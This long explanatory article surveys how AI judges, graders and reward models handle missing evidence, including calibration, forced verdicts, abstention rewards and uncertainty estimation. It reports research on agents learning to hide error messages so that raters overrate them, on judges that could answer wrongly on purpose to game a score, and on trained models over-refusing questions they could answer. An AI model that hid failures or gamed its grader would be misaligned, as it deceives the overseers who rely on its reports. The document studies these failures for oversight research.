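A chatbot's developer might use the user's next message in place of the laboratory test, because people probably respond differently to good and bad answers. But talkative users may be more likely both to rate an answer and to send a friendly reply. Friendly replies would then be more common after rated answers than after unrated ones, even when the answers were equally good, and the estimate could be wrong.

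## What happens when judges and overseers cannot say "cannot tell"?

Methods for learning from hidden rewards need a monitor that marks a missing reward as missing. People and language models that grade outputs often have to give a score or pick a winner even when they lack the evidence to do so. Someone else, the overseer, then uses the scores to decide which outputs to trust, inspect or discard. The overseer needs those scores to be calibrated, so that among outputs scored 0.2, for example, about a fifth are good.

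Suppose 100 outputs have a score of 0. The grader examined 60 and found that they failed. It never graded the other 40, half of which are good. If a score of 0 were calibrated, none of the outputs would be good, but here 20 are. An overseer who takes 0 to mean failure will discard all 100, including the 20 good ones.

An overseer who suspects the problem still doesn't know where to look. A random 20 of the 100 outputs would include four good ones on average, while a random 20 of the ungraded outputs would include ten. Changing every 0 to 0.2 would restore calibration, since a fifth of the outputs are good, but the overseer would still have to search all 100. Scores of 0 for the failures and 0.5 for the ungraded outputs would also be calibrated, and the overseer could find the ungraded ones, as long as no graded outputs also scored 0.5.

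### When raters see only part of the work

Human raters can also lack evidence, because they often see only part of what an AI system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse the consequences mathematically. In their model, raters form beliefs about what might have happened and tend to prefer whichever attempt has the higher expected value under those beliefs. Training on their choices then maximises how good the work looks to them, which can differ from how good it is. For each attempt, the theory defines two errors:

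overestimation = max(0, apparent value − true value)

underestimation = max(0, true value − apparent value)

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better to raters than the best policy does and they overestimate it more on average. It shows *overjustification* if raters underestimate it less than they underestimate the best policy but its true value is lower, for example because it spends effort proving that it did the work.

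Lang and colleagues prove that when a policy looks best to raters but isn't, the raters must on average overestimate it more than the best policy, underestimate it less, or both, provided that chance plays no part in what they see. This follows because a policy's average apparent value minus its average true value equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation, and that difference is larger for the policy that only looks best.

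In one of their examples, an agent installs software, and the rater sees only a log. If the agent suppresses error messages, the log looks the same whether an installation failed or the agent never attempted it. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0. A rater who sees no message and considers both explanations equally likely will value the attempt at −3. That is better than the −5 for a visible failure, so training favours hiding errors. The same is true whenever the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure below 5/6.

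More suspicious raters cause a different problem. Suppose the installation would succeed only 10% of the time, so the agent should leave it alone, but raters assume a 90% chance of a hidden failure whenever the log is silent. Leaving the installation alone produces a silent log, so raters score it at −5.4, which is worse than the −5 for a visible failure. Training therefore favours a pointless attempt that the rater can see, which is called overjustification.

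The raters' estimate of −3 is a reasonable average over two possibilities, but it doesn't show that they don't know which one happened. A developer who knew they were unsure could check the machine. Lang and colleagues also show that the problem would disappear if raters knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly from that, but a policy changes during training, and raters' beliefs may not keep up.

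*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) concludes that if an evaluator makes mistakes that a question-answering agent can learn to predict, a capable agent does best by giving the answer the evaluator expects, even when the agent has better information.

### Modelling what raters believe

If developers knew what raters believed, they could interpret the raters' choices correctly. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated raters in four cases where ordinary training failed to find the best policy. Accounting for the raters' beliefs produced the best policy in three of them, although the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck.

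The fourth case failed because the feedback couldn't show the developer whether raters value a successful installation differently when the agent has suppressed errors. The log is the same either way, so more feedback of this kind wouldn't help.

The approach also requires a probability for every possible sequence of events, which nobody could write down for a realistic task. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling beliefs about fewer features instead. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball, and people watching a video sometimes thought it had grasped the ball. A developer who knew this could treat their approval as approval of grasping, not of hovering.

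This can work only if raters' beliefs vary enough. If they always believed that a robot that grasped the ball had also lifted it, their ratings couldn't show how much they valued each action. Lang and Forré suggest building the belief model from a large AI model's internal representations, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the idea.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that existing belief models have to be specified by hand and don't transfer to free-form tasks. They instead train a monitor to search the full record of an agent's work for deception, and report less deception than with earlier methods. Their ideal scoring rule gives the monitor one point for a correct accusation, zero for correctly reporting no deception, and minus one for anything else. Answering "cannot tell" would therefore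 be penalised as heavily as a false accusation.

### Judges that give a verdict anyway

Adding an "unknown" option doesn't guarantee that a judge will use it. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested four language models as judges on 285 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims with evidence collected by human annotators. The prompt included this evidence, so the judges did not have to search for it. They could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient.

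The main prompt strongly encouraged the "conflicting" label. It listed four situations that called for it, gave three examples and told judges not to treat a mixed case as a refutation. A neutral prompt only named and briefly explained the labels. The table shows how often judges answered "supported" or "refuted" when the dataset's label was "conflicting" or "insufficient".

| Judge | Conflicting, main prompt | Insufficient, main prompt | Conflicting, neutral prompt |
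|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 64.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% | 63.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% | 59.3% |

Only 35 claims had insufficient evidence, so those percentages are rough. On a second, artificially constructed dataset, the judges gave a definite verdict on 38–48% of the claims with insufficient evidence.

Judges often identified the conflict when Xu asked about it directly. GPT-5.6 Terra had given one-sided verdicts on 44 claims with conflicting evidence. When asked in a fresh conversation, it identified the conflict for 29 of them. Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. For the other two models, the test was too unreliable to interpret. These results suggest that many of the errors arise when the judge chooses a label rather than when it reads the evidence.

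Filtering by confidence wouldn't solve the problem. An earlier panel of three judges averaged 0.90 confidence when it wrongly gave a one-sided verdict on conflicting evidence, and 0.93 when it correctly gave a definite verdict. Any threshold that removed most errors would also remove many correct verdicts.

The true error rates are uncertain because the dataset's labels may be wrong. Xu had two people review 20 of the claims. One thought three should keep the "conflicting" label and the other thought two should, but they chose none of the same claims.

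A definite verdict on insufficient evidence may still be true. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) doesn't count such verdicts as clear errors, since models often answer correctly from memory. Answering from memory may be acceptable if the judge's job is to decide whether a claim is true, but it is a problem if an overseer assumes that the supplied evidence justified the verdict.

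Judges of images and text also differ in how readily they abstain. When *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) allowed judges to answer "N/A", GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL used it on nearly half of one category of flawed test cases, but LLaVA-Critic rarely did. The scores that judges did give were as unreliable as when "N/A" was not an option.

### How a judge's doubt spreads to a whole subject

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) found in 814 training runs that a judge that can only accept or reject answers can also distort training. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The judge had no way to express ignorance about an answer. Accepted answers earned 1, rejected answers earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5.

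The judges estimated the probability that each answer was correct. At a threshold of 50%, one judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, including many wrong ones, so the models learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore tested stricter thresholds. In the strictest version, the judge accepted only 35% of answers. It gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic but rejected it because the threshold had risen to about 98%.

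Among the 750 training questions, Llama correctly answered twelve about the capitals of former states, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama refused to answer 98% of new questions about former states whose capitals it had known. With the four judges that Yue and Vance tested at this strictness, it refused only 1–6% of questions about present-day capitals.

Strictness alone doesn't explain this. When they instead used the answer key and added random rejections until the model abstained equally often, Llama refused 50% of the questions about former capitals. In a more direct test, they copied a judge's verdicts at a more lenient threshold and changed only the twelve about former capitals. Llama refused 5% of the new questions when all twelve verdicts were acceptances and 90% when all were rejections.

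Llama could still name the capitals. When the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused. Overall accuracy and abstention rates didn't reveal the problem, because they were similar to those of a model trained with equally strict random rejections. An overseer would have had to look at refusals by subject to find it.

Using several judges didn't help because they doubted the same answers. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct answers, and the trained models refused to answer questions about 85–95% of the former capitals they had known.

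A verdict of "unknown" might have prevented this. If the judge had marked "Rome" as unknown and training had given it a reward of 0.5, refusing to answer would have earned no more than answering. Yue and Vance did not test this, and the change would also have reduced the incentive to withhold wrong answers that the judge was unsure about.

They did test a method without a judge. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model and, if at least 20 agreed, treated that answer as correct. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. On average, this method scored within 0.2 points out of 100 of training with the answer key, and Llama refused only 11% of the former-capital questions. But the cutoff of 20 was too low for one model that was overconfident on one dataset, so developers need some labelled examples to set the cutoff.

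These experiments used short questions and fairly small models. Yue and Vance also looked for the effect in a task where models learned to refuse requests, but the judge's rejections there weren't concentrated in particular categories. It is therefore unclear how often judges cause this problem in longer, more open-ended work.

### Showing the judge more

The most direct remedy is to give judges the evidence they lack. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) compared the same judges with and without the source material behind an output. In one case, someone wanted to know what people typically pay to build another storey onto their home, and an AI assistant replied that its sources didn't give enough information, even though one of them gave a price range. The judge missed this error in all three attempts without the sources but found it when given them.

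Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty outputs a judge flags and the share of good outputs it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5. On one collection of datasets, three judges scored 0.565–0.587 without the sources and 0.775–0.795 with them. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but all three scored much higher with the sources than any of them did without.

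Judges don't need to see the whole source, since showing them the most relevant 11% preserved 98% of their ability to find errors. Adding more material can even be harmful. On news summaries, giving the judge the article improved its precision, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that improvement, perhaps because many different summaries are acceptable.

Kumar and colleagues also tested what happens when a model revises its answers using comments from a judge that can't see the instructions the model has to follow. The share of requirements that the model met fell from 84% to 70%, whereas simply telling it to revise raised the share to 87%. "Cannot tell" would have been more useful here than the judge's comments. The main test was unusually harsh because the judge didn't see the task at all, but a judge that saw the user's request without the detailed requirements did almost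 as much damage.

Computer tasks also leave much of the evidence outside a judge's view. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared automatic verdicts with human ones on 120 tasks. A language model that judged from the agent's recorded steps agreed with people on 95 tasks, while a program that read the final state of the application agreed on 113.

### Letting the judge look for evidence

A judge can also gather evidence itself by opening files, running code or searching the web before it decides, which researchers call Agent-as-a-Judge. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared five such judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. Those benchmarks mostly test whether a judge shares people's preferences, so they may miss the benefit of finding evidence that nobody supplied. The survey lists cost among the open problems.

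Some of these systems also report what they couldn't establish. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) produces a certificate that lists its checks, the evidence and any unresolved questions. On 445 recorded attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks, it was more accurate than the best judge it was compared with. An overseer can use the unresolved questions to decide what to inspect, which a single score wouldn't allow.

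More searching doesn't always help. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a fact-checker on 293 claims. When the evidence was easy to find, one search retrieved all of it for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. More elaborate searches made two to nine times as many calls to the language model without a consistent gain in accuracy. With much larger collections of documents, single-search accuracy fell by 17–29 points, and the elaborate searches did not recover the loss.

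This does not contradict the results from *OpenComputer*, because a program that opens the application can check whether the agent completed the task, whereas repeated searches may keep returning passages that don't settle the claim.

### Training on cases with the evidence removed

Developers can also train judges to notice when evidence is missing. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) first tests whether judges depend on the evidence they cite. A judge gives a verdict and identifies the sentences that support it. The researchers then delete those sentences and ask again, for several rounds. A judge that relies on the evidence should soon answer "not enough information".

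Existing models often kept their original verdict after the evidence they cited was removed. In one example, a model had cited a sentence to support the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. When that sentence was removed, the model gave the same verdict and cited an unrelated sentence. It had probably learned the answer in training.

Their training method, REAL, uses two versions of each example. With the full set of sentences, the judge learns to give the correct verdict and cite the evidence. With the evidence removed, it learns to answer "not enough information". The training objective gives both versions equal weight:

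loss = −log P(correct verdict and evidence | all sentences) − log P("not enough information" | evidence removed)

On four datasets, judges trained this way relied more on the evidence than judges with standard training did, and were no less accurate at ordinary fact-checking. But both the training and the test remove evidence by deleting sentences, so the improvement may not fully carry over to evidence that is missing for other reasons.

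The method could also teach a judge to abstain too often. Annotators usually mark enough evidence to settle a claim, not every relevant sentence. If a sentence supporting the claim remains after the marked ones are removed, training penalizes the judge for a correct verdict. To reduce this risk, Deng and colleagues had three other models look for more evidence and removed any sentence that most of them identified.

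### When "cannot tell" is the mistake

Too many "cannot tell" verdicts can waste an overseer's time or hide a fault in the judge. Pavlíček and colleagues examined 34 claims that their fact-checker marked "not enough information" when the correct label was definite. In 33 cases, the judge had all the evidence that the annotators considered necessary. It abstained in 15 of those cases, and in the other 18 automatic rules changed its definite verdict to "not enough information".

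One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. In its written reasoning, the judge correctly concluded that the evidence refuted this, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. That verdict required a supporting passage, and there was none, so a rule changed it to "not enough information". The rule replaced one wrong answer with another, and anyone who read only the final label might have searched for more evidence when the judge already had enough.

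On the AVeriTeC claims, these rules reduced accuracy by six percentage points, to 65%. The same risk applies to *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026), which replaces a verdict with "unknown" if the judge fails to cite valid evidence for it. This rule makes sense when the judge has guessed, but it can also discard a sound verdict because of a faulty citation. Recording whether the judge or a rule produced each unknown verdict would help an overseer tell these cases apart.

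Prompts that encourage judges to express uncertainty can have a similar drawback. Xu asked judges to list the evidence on each side before giving a verdict. For GPT-5.6 Terra, this prevented 17 unjustified definite verdicts but added 11 false reports of conflicting evidence. For gpt-oss-120b, it prevented 14 unjustified verdicts and added no false reports.

An imperfect judge can still make inspection more efficient. Suppose that, in the example of 100 outputs with a score of 0, the judge also mislabels 30 of the 60 failures as unknown. The overseer then has 70 unknown outputs to inspect, 20 of which are good, so finding each good one takes 3.5 inspections on average. It would take two with perfect labels and five with no labels.

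## Can a reward model be trained to report its ignorance truthfully?

An "unknown" label can save an overseer work even if the judge sometimes misuses it. But a reward model can learn to report ignorance, with that label or otherwise, only if its training encourages such reports. Whether training does so depends on what raters can record and how the training objective scores the model's reports.

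### What raters can record

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the way developers collect comparisons determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. Forced choices hide a rater's ignorance just as they hide indifference.

Some datasets allow ties. The Bradley-Terry model has no place for them, because its two probabilities always add up to 1. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes two older models that make room for a tie. In the Rao-Kupper model of 1967, an output needs a clear lead to win. If d = r(a) − r(b), then

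P(a wins) = σ(d − α), P(b wins) = σ(−d − α), P(tie) = 1 − P(a wins) − P(b wins)

With α = 1, outputs with equal scores tie 46% of the time, and outputs 2 points apart tie 22%. Davidson's 1970 model instead makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning.

In both models, a tie is evidence that the two scores are close, which is correct if the rater was indifferent. But if a rater chose "tie" because they couldn't follow either of two legal opinions, training will pull the scores together even if one opinion is much better. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports that modelling ties improves preference learning, and suggests that more human-labelled data with ties would help. Such data would still mix indifference with ignorance unless raters had a "cannot judge" option.

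In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), an influential early experiment, people who compared two video clips could call them equally good or say they couldn't compare them. Training treated equally good clips as an even split and left out the pairs people couldn't compare. This avoids counting those pairs as ties, but the reward model never learns which outputs people find impossible to judge. A developer could train the model to predict that separately, but the prediction would measure the raters' ignorance, not the reward model's own. The model's ignorance may be much greater when an output is easy for people to judge but unlike anything in the training data.

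### Why one label per output is not enough

Developers already know how to train a model to report an honest probability. They use a proper scoring rule, a penalty that a forecaster minimises in expectation by reporting the probability it believes. A common one is the Brier score, (q − y)², where q is the reported probability of approval and y is 1 if the rater approves and 0 otherwise. If the forecaster believes that the probability is p, it expects a penalty of

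p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when q = p. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.5 and 0.30 for reporting 1.

Now suppose we want the forecaster to report a whole distribution over the approval rate θ, so that we can see how much it knows. Let L(R, 1) be the penalty for a report R if the rater approves, and L(R, 0) the penalty if the rater disapproves. The expected penalty is

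E[θ × L(R, 1) + (1 − θ) × L(R, 0)] = m × L(R, 1) + (1 − m) × L(R, 0)

where m is the mean of the forecaster's belief about θ. Nothing else about the belief affects the result. A forecaster who is certain that raters split evenly has m = 0.5, and so does one who has no idea what raters think. Every possible report has the same expected penalty for both of them, so the same report is best for both. Adding a bonus for wide distributions would encourage both forecasters to report wide ones, and a bonus for narrow distributions would have the opposite effect on both.

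Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) studied this problem in general and concluded that there "seems to be no" penalty that makes a learner report its ignorance faithfully. Their theorems cover two broad classes of penalty. Penalties in the first class are always lower for the report that gives the observed label a higher probability on average, while those in the second are sometimes lower for a vaguer report. The theorem for classification seems slightly too strong as stated, because the Brier score of a distribution's mean belongs to the first class, and an honest forecaster can't improve on its expected score by lying. However, every other distribution with the same mean scores equally well, so this exception doesn't help. The short argument above is enough to show that no penalty based on one label can make the honest distribution the *only* best report.

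It may be possible to estimate ignorance despite this result. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about it has to be Bayesian and requires a prior. Reward models with a Bayesian last layer already work this way.

### What evidential deep learning measures

Evidential deep learning is meant to avoid such calculations. A single neural network outputs the parameters of a distribution over probabilities, such as the two parameters of a Beta distribution. This takes much less computation than an ensemble. The usual training objective is a penalty for poor predictions plus w times a penalty for departing from a flat distribution, where w is a weight the developer chooses.

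Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what many of these objectives teach a network that has unlimited data and can represent any distribution. For an output with approval rate θ, the answer is

Beta(1 + θ/w, 1 + (1 − θ)/w)

This formula does not include the amount of training data. With an even split and w = 0.01, the network should return Beta(51, 51), as if 100 people had rated the output. With w = 0.5, it should return Beta(2, 2), as if two people had. By choosing w, the developer in effect chooses how many ratings the output appears to have received.

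Other critics reach similar conclusions. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that these measures of ignorance are relative rather than absolute. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) call a version for predicting quantities a heuristic.

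The best defence of evidential networks is that they often work in practice, especially for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Shen and colleagues accept this, but argue that the networks do so despite measuring uncertainty poorly. That might satisfy a developer who only wants a warning about strange outputs, but it shouldn't satisfy anyone who wants to know how much evidence lies behind a score. They propose training several models on resampled data and teaching one evidential network to reproduce the variation among them. This improved results, but it brings back much of the computation that evidential networks were meant to save.

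### Asking two raters

A more direct solution is to collect two independent labels for each output. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that sees an X-ray and predicts a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. The scans that get this prediction may all be ambiguous. Or they may all be clear to a doctor, with half showing a bone that needs a cast, but the model can't tell which half. If one doctor labels each scan, half the labels are "cast" in both cases. A second doctor's label distinguishes the cases, because the two doctors disagree about half of the ambiguous scans but never about the clear ones.

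The same reasoning applies to approval. Two independent raters both approve with probability E[θ²], so

P(both approve) − P(approve)² = E[θ²] − (E[θ])² = variance of θ

This variance measures how much the approval rate differs among outputs that the model can't tell apart.

| What the model knows | P(approve) | P(both approve) | Variance | P(second approves if first did) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters split evenly | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
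| Any approval rate is equally likely | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| Raters are unanimous, but which way is unknown | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, prove a general version of this result and turn it into a training method. The model predicts one rater's label, then sees that label and predicts a second rater's. If its estimate of the approval rate is correct, seeing the first label can't improve its second prediction. They compare this to a student looking at a classmate's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't know the subject. The trained model needs no rater. It estimates the probability of an answer, then estimates it again as if a rater had just given that answer, and the increase measures its ignorance.

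The method's estimates of ignorance were better calibrated than those of existing methods on a set of ambiguous images labeled by many people. In small artificial language and navigation tasks, it also detected false statements and unsafe actions, although the training data contained no such errors.

Reward model developers may not need to pay for two labels on everything. Ahdritz and colleagues describe a method that starts with an ordinary calibrated model, groups inputs by their predictions and collects repeated labels within each group. If the model predicts an approval rate of m, and two raters disagree about a share D of the outputs in that group, then

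variance = m(1 − m) − D/2

With m = 0.5, a disagreement rate of 50% gives a variance of 0, so the model has nothing left to learn about those outputs. A rate of 20% gives 0.15, which means most of its uncertainty is ignorance.

The labels must be independent. If raters who would otherwise split evenly copy each other, their labels will always agree, and the model will seem ignorant when it isn't. Some questions, such as whether a particular patient recovered, can't have a second independent label. Two labels reveal only the variance. More labels would reveal more about the distribution, but the amount of data required grows quickly.

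A bigger problem for reward models is that the guarantees hold only on average, over outputs like the labelled ones. As training changes the policy, it may produce outputs that have no labels, let alone two. The method also can't detect a mistake that all the raters share, because it measures ignorance about what raters would say.

### Reports and labels that give a range

Another option is to ask for a range instead of a distribution. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, consider a forecaster whose beliefs form a credal set, such as a chance of rain between 50% and 70%. Under an ordinary scoring rule, the best report depends on which probability in the range the forecaster uses, so the forecaster is left undecided about what to report.

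Singh and colleagues propose that the decision-maker explain how it will use the range, for example by taking an average or planning for the worst case. The forecaster can then use the same rule to compare possible reports. But a forecaster that knew the exact rule could misreport anything the rule ignores, such as the upper end of the range when only the lower end matters. The decision-maker therefore announces several possible rules with their probabilities, and the score depends on which one is drawn at random. They prove that reporting the true range can then be the forecaster's only best option.

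This works for a forecaster that already has a range of beliefs and is willing to weigh them by someone else's rule, but it probably won't create such beliefs in a neural network. Suppose a developer used the Brier score as a training penalty, applying it to the lower end of the range on half of the examples and to the upper end on the other half. Ordinary training minimises the average penalty on the actual labels, so it would push both ends towards the mean approval rate and the range would disappear.

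Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, use labels that are themselves ranges of probabilities. An annotator might say that there is at least a 70% chance that a picture shows a cat, which is consistent with many probability distributions. Their network makes two predictions. A "pessimistic" part minimises the largest penalty that any of these distributions would give, and an "optimistic" part minimises the smallest. They measure ignorance by the gap between the two predictions.

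In their experiments, Wang and Chau built the ranges from ordinary labels by treating the most popular answer's share of support as a minimum. If 7 of 10 raters approve, the label becomes "at least 0.7". The pessimistic prediction then moves towards 0.7 and the optimistic one towards 1, for a gap of 0.3. The method achieved a good balance of accuracy, calibration and withholding answers at the right times.

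For a reward model, however, this construction has a serious flaw, because it uses the share of raters who approve and ignores how many raters there are. A single approval counts as 100% support and gives no gap, while 50 approvals from 100 raters give a gap of 0.5. Walley's intervals would make better labels, since they narrow as ratings accumulate. An interval of [0.49, 0.51] for the evenly split output would put the two predictions only about 0.01 apart, while [0, 1] for an output that nobody has rated would put them 0.5 apart.

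Even then, the gap would show how uncertain the labels were for similar outputs. It might not be wide for an output unlike any in the training data. The theoretical guarantee also assumes that the ranges contain the true distribution.

### Putting a price on "unknown"

A simpler approach is to let the grader answer "unknown" and decide what that answer should earn. Suppose a verdict of "good" or "bad" earns +1 if it matches an expert's and −λ if it doesn't, while "unknown" earns 0. If the grader's preferred verdict is right with probability p, giving it earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. This is positive above the same threshold that Manchingal and colleagues use for answers:

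p > λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold is 50% for λ = 1, 80% for λ = 4 and about 95% for λ = 20. When a grader has only two verdicts, the likelier one has at least a 50% chance of being right, so "unknown" is only worth using if λ is above 1.

We can try λ = 4 on the four outputs used earlier to compare notations, using Laplace's estimates of the chance of approval. The output that 100 raters rejected has a 1% chance, so the grader labels it "bad". The barely rated output has a 25% chance, and the evenly split and unrated outputs each have a 50% chance, so the grader labels all three "unknown". This scoring separates disapproval from uncertainty, but it doesn't separate ignorance from disagreement, because the expected reward again depends only on the mean. A developer who needs to tell ignorance from disagreement would still need something like paired labels.

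Reward schemes that allow abstention are closely related to proper scoring rules. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding up the rewards for many thresholds produces a reward for reporting confidence honestly. If each threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), a right answer with confidence c earns 2c − c² and a wrong one earns −c², which is the reward used in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. With a single threshold, the choice to answer or abstain reveals only whether the grader's confidence is above that threshold.

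They also warn that training on the Brier score alone can teach a model to answer wrongly on purpose. An honest answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.21, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence has none. A grader can't use this trick on outputs that someone else wrote, but it might if it could choose which claims to check.

### What happens when models can abstain

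Most evidence about giving abstention its own reward comes from models that answer questions. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with λ = 1, so that abstaining earned 0, and compared them with models that got −1 for both wrong answers and abstentions. Across four question sets with retrieved documents, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 52.2% right and 47.7% wrong when abstaining earned −1, so it almost never abstained. When abstaining earned 0, it averaged 44.4% right and 18.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. The share of wrong answers was therefore 28.9 percentage points lower, while the share of right answers was 7.8 points lower.

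In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) varied λ in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. On logic puzzles, a small model with λ = 0 gave wrong answers about 15% of the time. With λ at 1, 2 or 5, fewer than 2% of its answers were wrong, and it abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. With λ = 20, it abstained on everything. On competition mathematics, raising λ from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and increased abstentions from almost none to 34%.

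The collapse at λ = 20 shows that a model may not apply the threshold separately to each question. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, predict when this happens. If a model is right with probability p when it answers, abstaining earns more than answering whenever λ exceeds

λ* = p / (1 − p)

This is the earlier threshold rearranged, with the model's average success rate replacing its confidence about one question. Their small model started with p = 0.701 on school mathematics, so λ* was about 2.3. With λ at about 9, both training runs ended with the model answering at most 3% of problems. With λ at about 3, slightly above the predicted limit, the model kept answering in the only run. In their explanation, abstaining earns more at first, but training also makes the model more accurate, which raises λ*. If accuracy improves before the model has stopped answering, it continues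 to answer.

A developer might avoid the collapse by starting with a small λ and raising it as accuracy improves. Bottman and Oblomkov tested a similar schedule on logic problems, where it kept a model's verdicts honest at least 67% of the time. With the same final rewards but no schedule, the share of honest verdicts fell to 4–15% before partly recovering.

Adjusting the abstention reward for each question is difficult with GRPO. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, tried raising it on hard questions, but this also raises the group's average reward. Suppose one of eight attempts is right, three are wrong and four abstain. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 moves the average from −0.25 to 0, which lowers the advantage of the right answer from 1.25 to 1 before division by the standard deviation. *TIAR* therefore calculates the advantages with the usual rewards, then adjusts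 only those of the abstentions. This beat the fixed reward on 17 of 31 test sets, a modest result from a single training run.

Stating the penalty for wrong answers in a prompt works much less well than training with it. Mohamadi and colleagues told eleven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that wrong answers would lose up to 100 points, and the models still typically abstained less than 1% of the time. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that models can also abstain more because of a prompt's wording rather than the stakes. Telling small open models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate from 20% to 91%, but raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% then lowered the rate by just 0.8 percentage points.

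### From answering to grading

The threshold formula and Moon's warning apply to graders as well as to models that answer questions. Returning "unknown" often doesn't show that a grader can identify what it can't judge. A developer should check whether the grader returns "unknown" more often when mistakes matter more, and whether it does so on the outputs it would otherwise misjudge.

The risk of collapse probably applies to reward models too. Bottman and Oblomkov also trained two small models to judge Python programs, which is the closest of these experiments to grading. Saying "correct" always earned a fixed reward, but saying "buggy" earned a reward only if the model gave an input that made the program fail. When reporting a bug earned slightly less on average than saying "correct", both models almost stopped reporting bugs. When it earned twice as much, they found bugs and still recognised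 nearly 80% of correct programs. When it earned three times as much, they called about half of the correct programs buggy.

An "unknown" verdict with a fixed reward resembles the "correct" verdict in this experiment, because the grader can always give it without proof. If the reward for "unknown" is too high, the grader may stop judging, and if it is too low, the grader will guess. The safe range depends on the grader's accuracy, so a reward that works for one grader or subject may fail for another.

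It is less certain that a grader trained this way would recognise its ignorance where developers most need it to. These experiments used questions with known answers or programs that a computer could check. A developer can train a grader on outputs that experts have judged, but would then rely on it for outputs that no expert has judged. The evidence on whether the skill transfers is mixed. Mohamadi and colleagues found that abstention learned on one set of medical questions carried over to another. Moon set a confidence threshold using one set of trivia questions and applied it to a different set. At a threshold of 75%, this method did worse there than simply telling the models that they could abstain.

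During training, the policy also changes in response to the grader's verdicts, whereas the questions in these studies stayed the same. The developer would therefore need experts to judge the policy's latest outputs, including some that the grader marked "unknown", to check whether the grader's reports of ignorance are still accurate.
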